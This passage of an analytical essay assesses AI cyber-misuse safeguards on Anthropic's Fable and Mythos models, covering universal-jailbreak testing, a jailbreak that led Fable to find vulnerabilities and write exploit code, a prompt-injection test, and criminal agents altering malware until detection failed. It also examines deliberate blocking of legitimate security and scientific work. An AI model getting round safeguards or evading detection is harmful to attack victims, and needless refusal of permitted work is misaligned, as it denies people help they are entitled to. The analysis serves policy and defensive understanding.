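The classifier for cyberattacks also has a limited scope. Anthropic excludes theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and fraud and scams that involve no malicious software, though separate filters cover some of these subjects. Much of what criminals want is text for scams, but the evidence for Fable's unusually strong safeguards comes mainly from tests of hacking.

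OpenAI also reserves its strongest cyber models for approved defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists OpenAI's latest such model, GPT-6 Cyber, at 61 per cent on a cybersecurity test and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 per cent. The companies used different tasks, so these scores do not show which model is better.

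Security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2 or to advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A developer can therefore give a hospital's security team and a member of the public the same model but permit different uses for each.

### How long experts need

The best independent evidence on whether safeguards are improving comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. UKTN (2025) reported that the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the increase at 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The increase applied only to certain kinds of harmful request, and the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

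Several hours of expert work would deter many of the people running small schemes on underground forums, but not a ransomware gang. The institute's times also leave out the accounts criminals may lose while they search.

Fable 5 held up better than the models in those tests, at least at first. In a bug bounty before its release, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. If researchers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, this result implies with about 95 per cent confidence that finding one takes more than 330 hours on average. But that calculation assumes all searchers are equally skilled, and the AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing.

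Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. By September, it had found no evidence of a Fable 5.1 jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its own scale.

Such statements may become harder to check. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit one. Without these tests, the public would have to rely more on the developers' own results and on testers the developers choose.

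### Why Fable and Mythos were missing from the misuse cases

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos. That case was illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. All the others involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The cases covered fraud, surveillance and weapons as well as hacking.

This could mean that the safeguards worked. Attackers clearly wanted Anthropic's best models, since one criminal attacked about thirty AI companies hoping to reach an unreleased Claude. Others had plenty of time and stolen keys. If Fable's safeguards had been as easy to get around with persuasive prompts as those on the older models, at least one of these people would probably have used it for an attack that Anthropic considered worth reporting.

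But the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the public could use Fable for only about 65 of those days. If 12 cyber cases were spread evenly over the period, about three would have happened while Fable was available. Even if a third of attackers preferred Fable, there would be a 30 per cent chance that none of those three used it. Investigations also take time, so some misuse from July and August may not have come to light before the report.

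Attackers may also have chosen easier models, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable. Price could also have driven them away. From 8 July, subscribers had to buy extra credits to use Fable, so a thief with a stolen subscription might not have been able to use it. If attackers switched to other models, Fable's safeguards stopped them from misusing Fable but did not necessarily prevent any crimes.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also complicates the count. A criminal using Fable could have a request blocked and get some help from Opus instead, which Anthropic might reasonably record as misuse of Opus.

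Finally, Anthropic can report only what it detects, and it chose these cases because they were notable or new. The 30-day records should make misuse of Fable easier to detect than misuse of a model whose traffic Anthropic keeps for less time. Misuse of Mythos may be harder to detect because its users are supposed to be security professionals. Many of them carry out simulated attacks, so a criminal using one of their accounts could look much like the owner.

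The absence of Fable and Mythos is therefore modest evidence that strong safeguards work. The evidence will be much stronger if the absence continues for another year in which Fable is widely available and attackers have time to try it.

### The June 2026 order

The US government was less confident in Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers.

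According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. Their method led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* called the order a misunderstanding and said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later tested other models and found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would set a standard no leading developer could meet.

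This is a strong argument if the jailbreak was that limited. In that case, criminals could have gotten the same help from another model, while defenders lost access to Fable for almost three weeks. But most of the public details come from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose from the order. A government that hears about a jailbreak three days after a launch also may not know whether it will lead to something worse.

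Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company said that researchers from CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) confirmed the models' return the next day, although Anthropic at first restored Mythos only to a set of American organisations.

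Because of the jailbreak, customers lost access to the model, and when they got it back, the improved classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

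A scale like this would help governments avoid treating every jailbreak as an emergency. It would also give jailbreaks lower scores as open-weight models improve, since criminals would already have more capable tools. That is reasonable for judging one jailbreak, but a closed model's falling scores could then reflect growing danger from open-weight models.

### What security workers lose

Fable blocks a lot of legitimate work deliberately. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

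| Group | Examples | How Fable 5 should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing code to exploit a flaw | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, listing public-facing systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

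Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do the work in the second group every day. It expects to block these requests until it has better ways of limiting them to people it can trust. In the third group, it blocks many requests it considers probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

At launch, Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, a figure that includes interventions over biology and suspected distillation. Even at that rate, most interventions may affect innocent users, because criminals are probably a tiny minority. Suppose the safeguards intervene in 4 per cent of sessions and one session in 10,000 is criminal. Out of 10,000 sessions, they would intervene in 400, and at least 399 of those would be innocent.

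Anthropic has reduced the problem since then. Version 5.1 allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and edit, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, where the source code is often unavailable. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Anthropic said the cyber safeguards had 60 per cent fewer false positives. They were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

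The safeguards can affect people who do no security work. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation and computational biology. None of the tasks involved hacking, as paddo points out. Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent. Anthropic attributed the gap to interventions by an earlier, less precise version of the cyber safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for customers. By November, Fable 5.2 was less than one percentage point behind Mythos 5.2 on a different test of scientific work.

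Sending flagged requests to an older model can even make customers less secure. A prompt injection is text hidden in a document or web page that tricks an AI agent into obeying an outsider. In one test of Fable 5.1 that paddo describes, the older fallback model gave all the answers in which an injection succeeded, while none of the 2,826 answers from Fable itself failed. Customers whose work resembles hacking may therefore get the model that is easier to attack.

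Keeping records for 30 days also has a drawback, since security firms often handle their clients' confidential information. Anthropic acknowledged that this rule was unpopular with customers. It plans to let businesses run the safety monitoring on records kept in their own systems.

### Who gets approved

Vetting lets legitimate testers avoid many of these blocks, but it tends to favour large organisations. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders and companies that run important infrastructure. SC Media reported that Anthropic had announced 150 more members about a week before Fable's release. The expansion was substantial, but tiny compared with the number of people who test software for flaws.

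Anthropic has since opened applications more widely, and according to its system card, vetted individuals can qualify. Still, a bank's security team can easily show who it is and which systems it may test, while someone who looks for bug bounties in the evenings may have no employer, business address or contract. Such people find flaws that companies' own staff miss, so turning them away harms the public too.

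Approval may not be enough for defenders, though the evidence here is one anonymous complaint. paddo quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to be in the verification programme and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another commenter said that approval covered a whole organisation rather than individual users. If so, a criminal might get looser safeguards by stealing the account of an employee who does no security work and may be less careful with passwords.

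There are already signs of demand for such accounts, including the prices that ReliaQuest found a forum seller asking. Anthropic's misuse cases show how much damage stolen access can do, but they involve ordinary API keys. Nobody has yet published a well-documented attack using a stolen Mythos account. Approving individual users for particular projects would limit what a thief could do, but would mean more paperwork for small teams.

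### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai faced a similar decision in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. For about two weeks before releasing the parameters, it offered the model through its own service, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. During that time, Z.ai could monitor users and cut them off, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

In two weeks, the security partners who tested the model could report serious problems and perhaps begin fixing some flaws in their own software, but most organisations would need much longer to install the fixes. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and they were still dealing with many newly discovered vulnerabilities.

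OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the warning is plausible given GLM-5.3's results. Earlier open-weight models were less alarming. Kimi K3, for example, did not build a complete working attack for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

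The delay did set a useful precedent, because Z.ai accepted that an open-weight model could be too dangerous to release immediately. A longer delay would give defenders more time without keeping the model closed forever. But it would keep independent researchers waiting, and a competitor could release a similar model first.

### Guarding models or preparing for attackers who have them

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Uren would prefer governments to focus on securing computer systems. In the summer of 2026, the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models, so even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep a given capability from criminals for only a limited time.

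Much of the crime in Anthropic's cases supports Uren's view. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The attacker used these and stolen access tokens for GitHub, a website where programmers store code, to get into most of the organisations they are known to have breached. A company that had removed the passwords and keys from its apps would have closed this route to every attacker, whichever model they used.

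But some traditional defences are becoming less effective. The Russian espionage group that used Claude had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents changed the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools. If an agent can alter those tools automatically, it makes more sense to limit what an intruder can do after getting in, for example by giving each account access only to the files its owner needs.

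Safeguarding models and securing computers compete less for money than the dispute suggests. AI developers pay for classifiers, while hospitals and shops pay to secure their own computers. If Anthropic spent less on safeguards for Fable, it would not spend the savings on repairing a hospital's network. The two priorities conflict more directly over access. Strict safeguards keep a model like Mythos from criminals, but also from many of the people who could use it to find flaws before criminals do.

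Wider access for defenders should therefore come before looser safeguards for everyone. It would help most if it included the volunteers and small companies that maintain widely used software, because they can fix a flaw once for all their users. A dental clinic will never apply for Mythos, and its security depends on whether its suppliers find and fix the flaws in their software in time.
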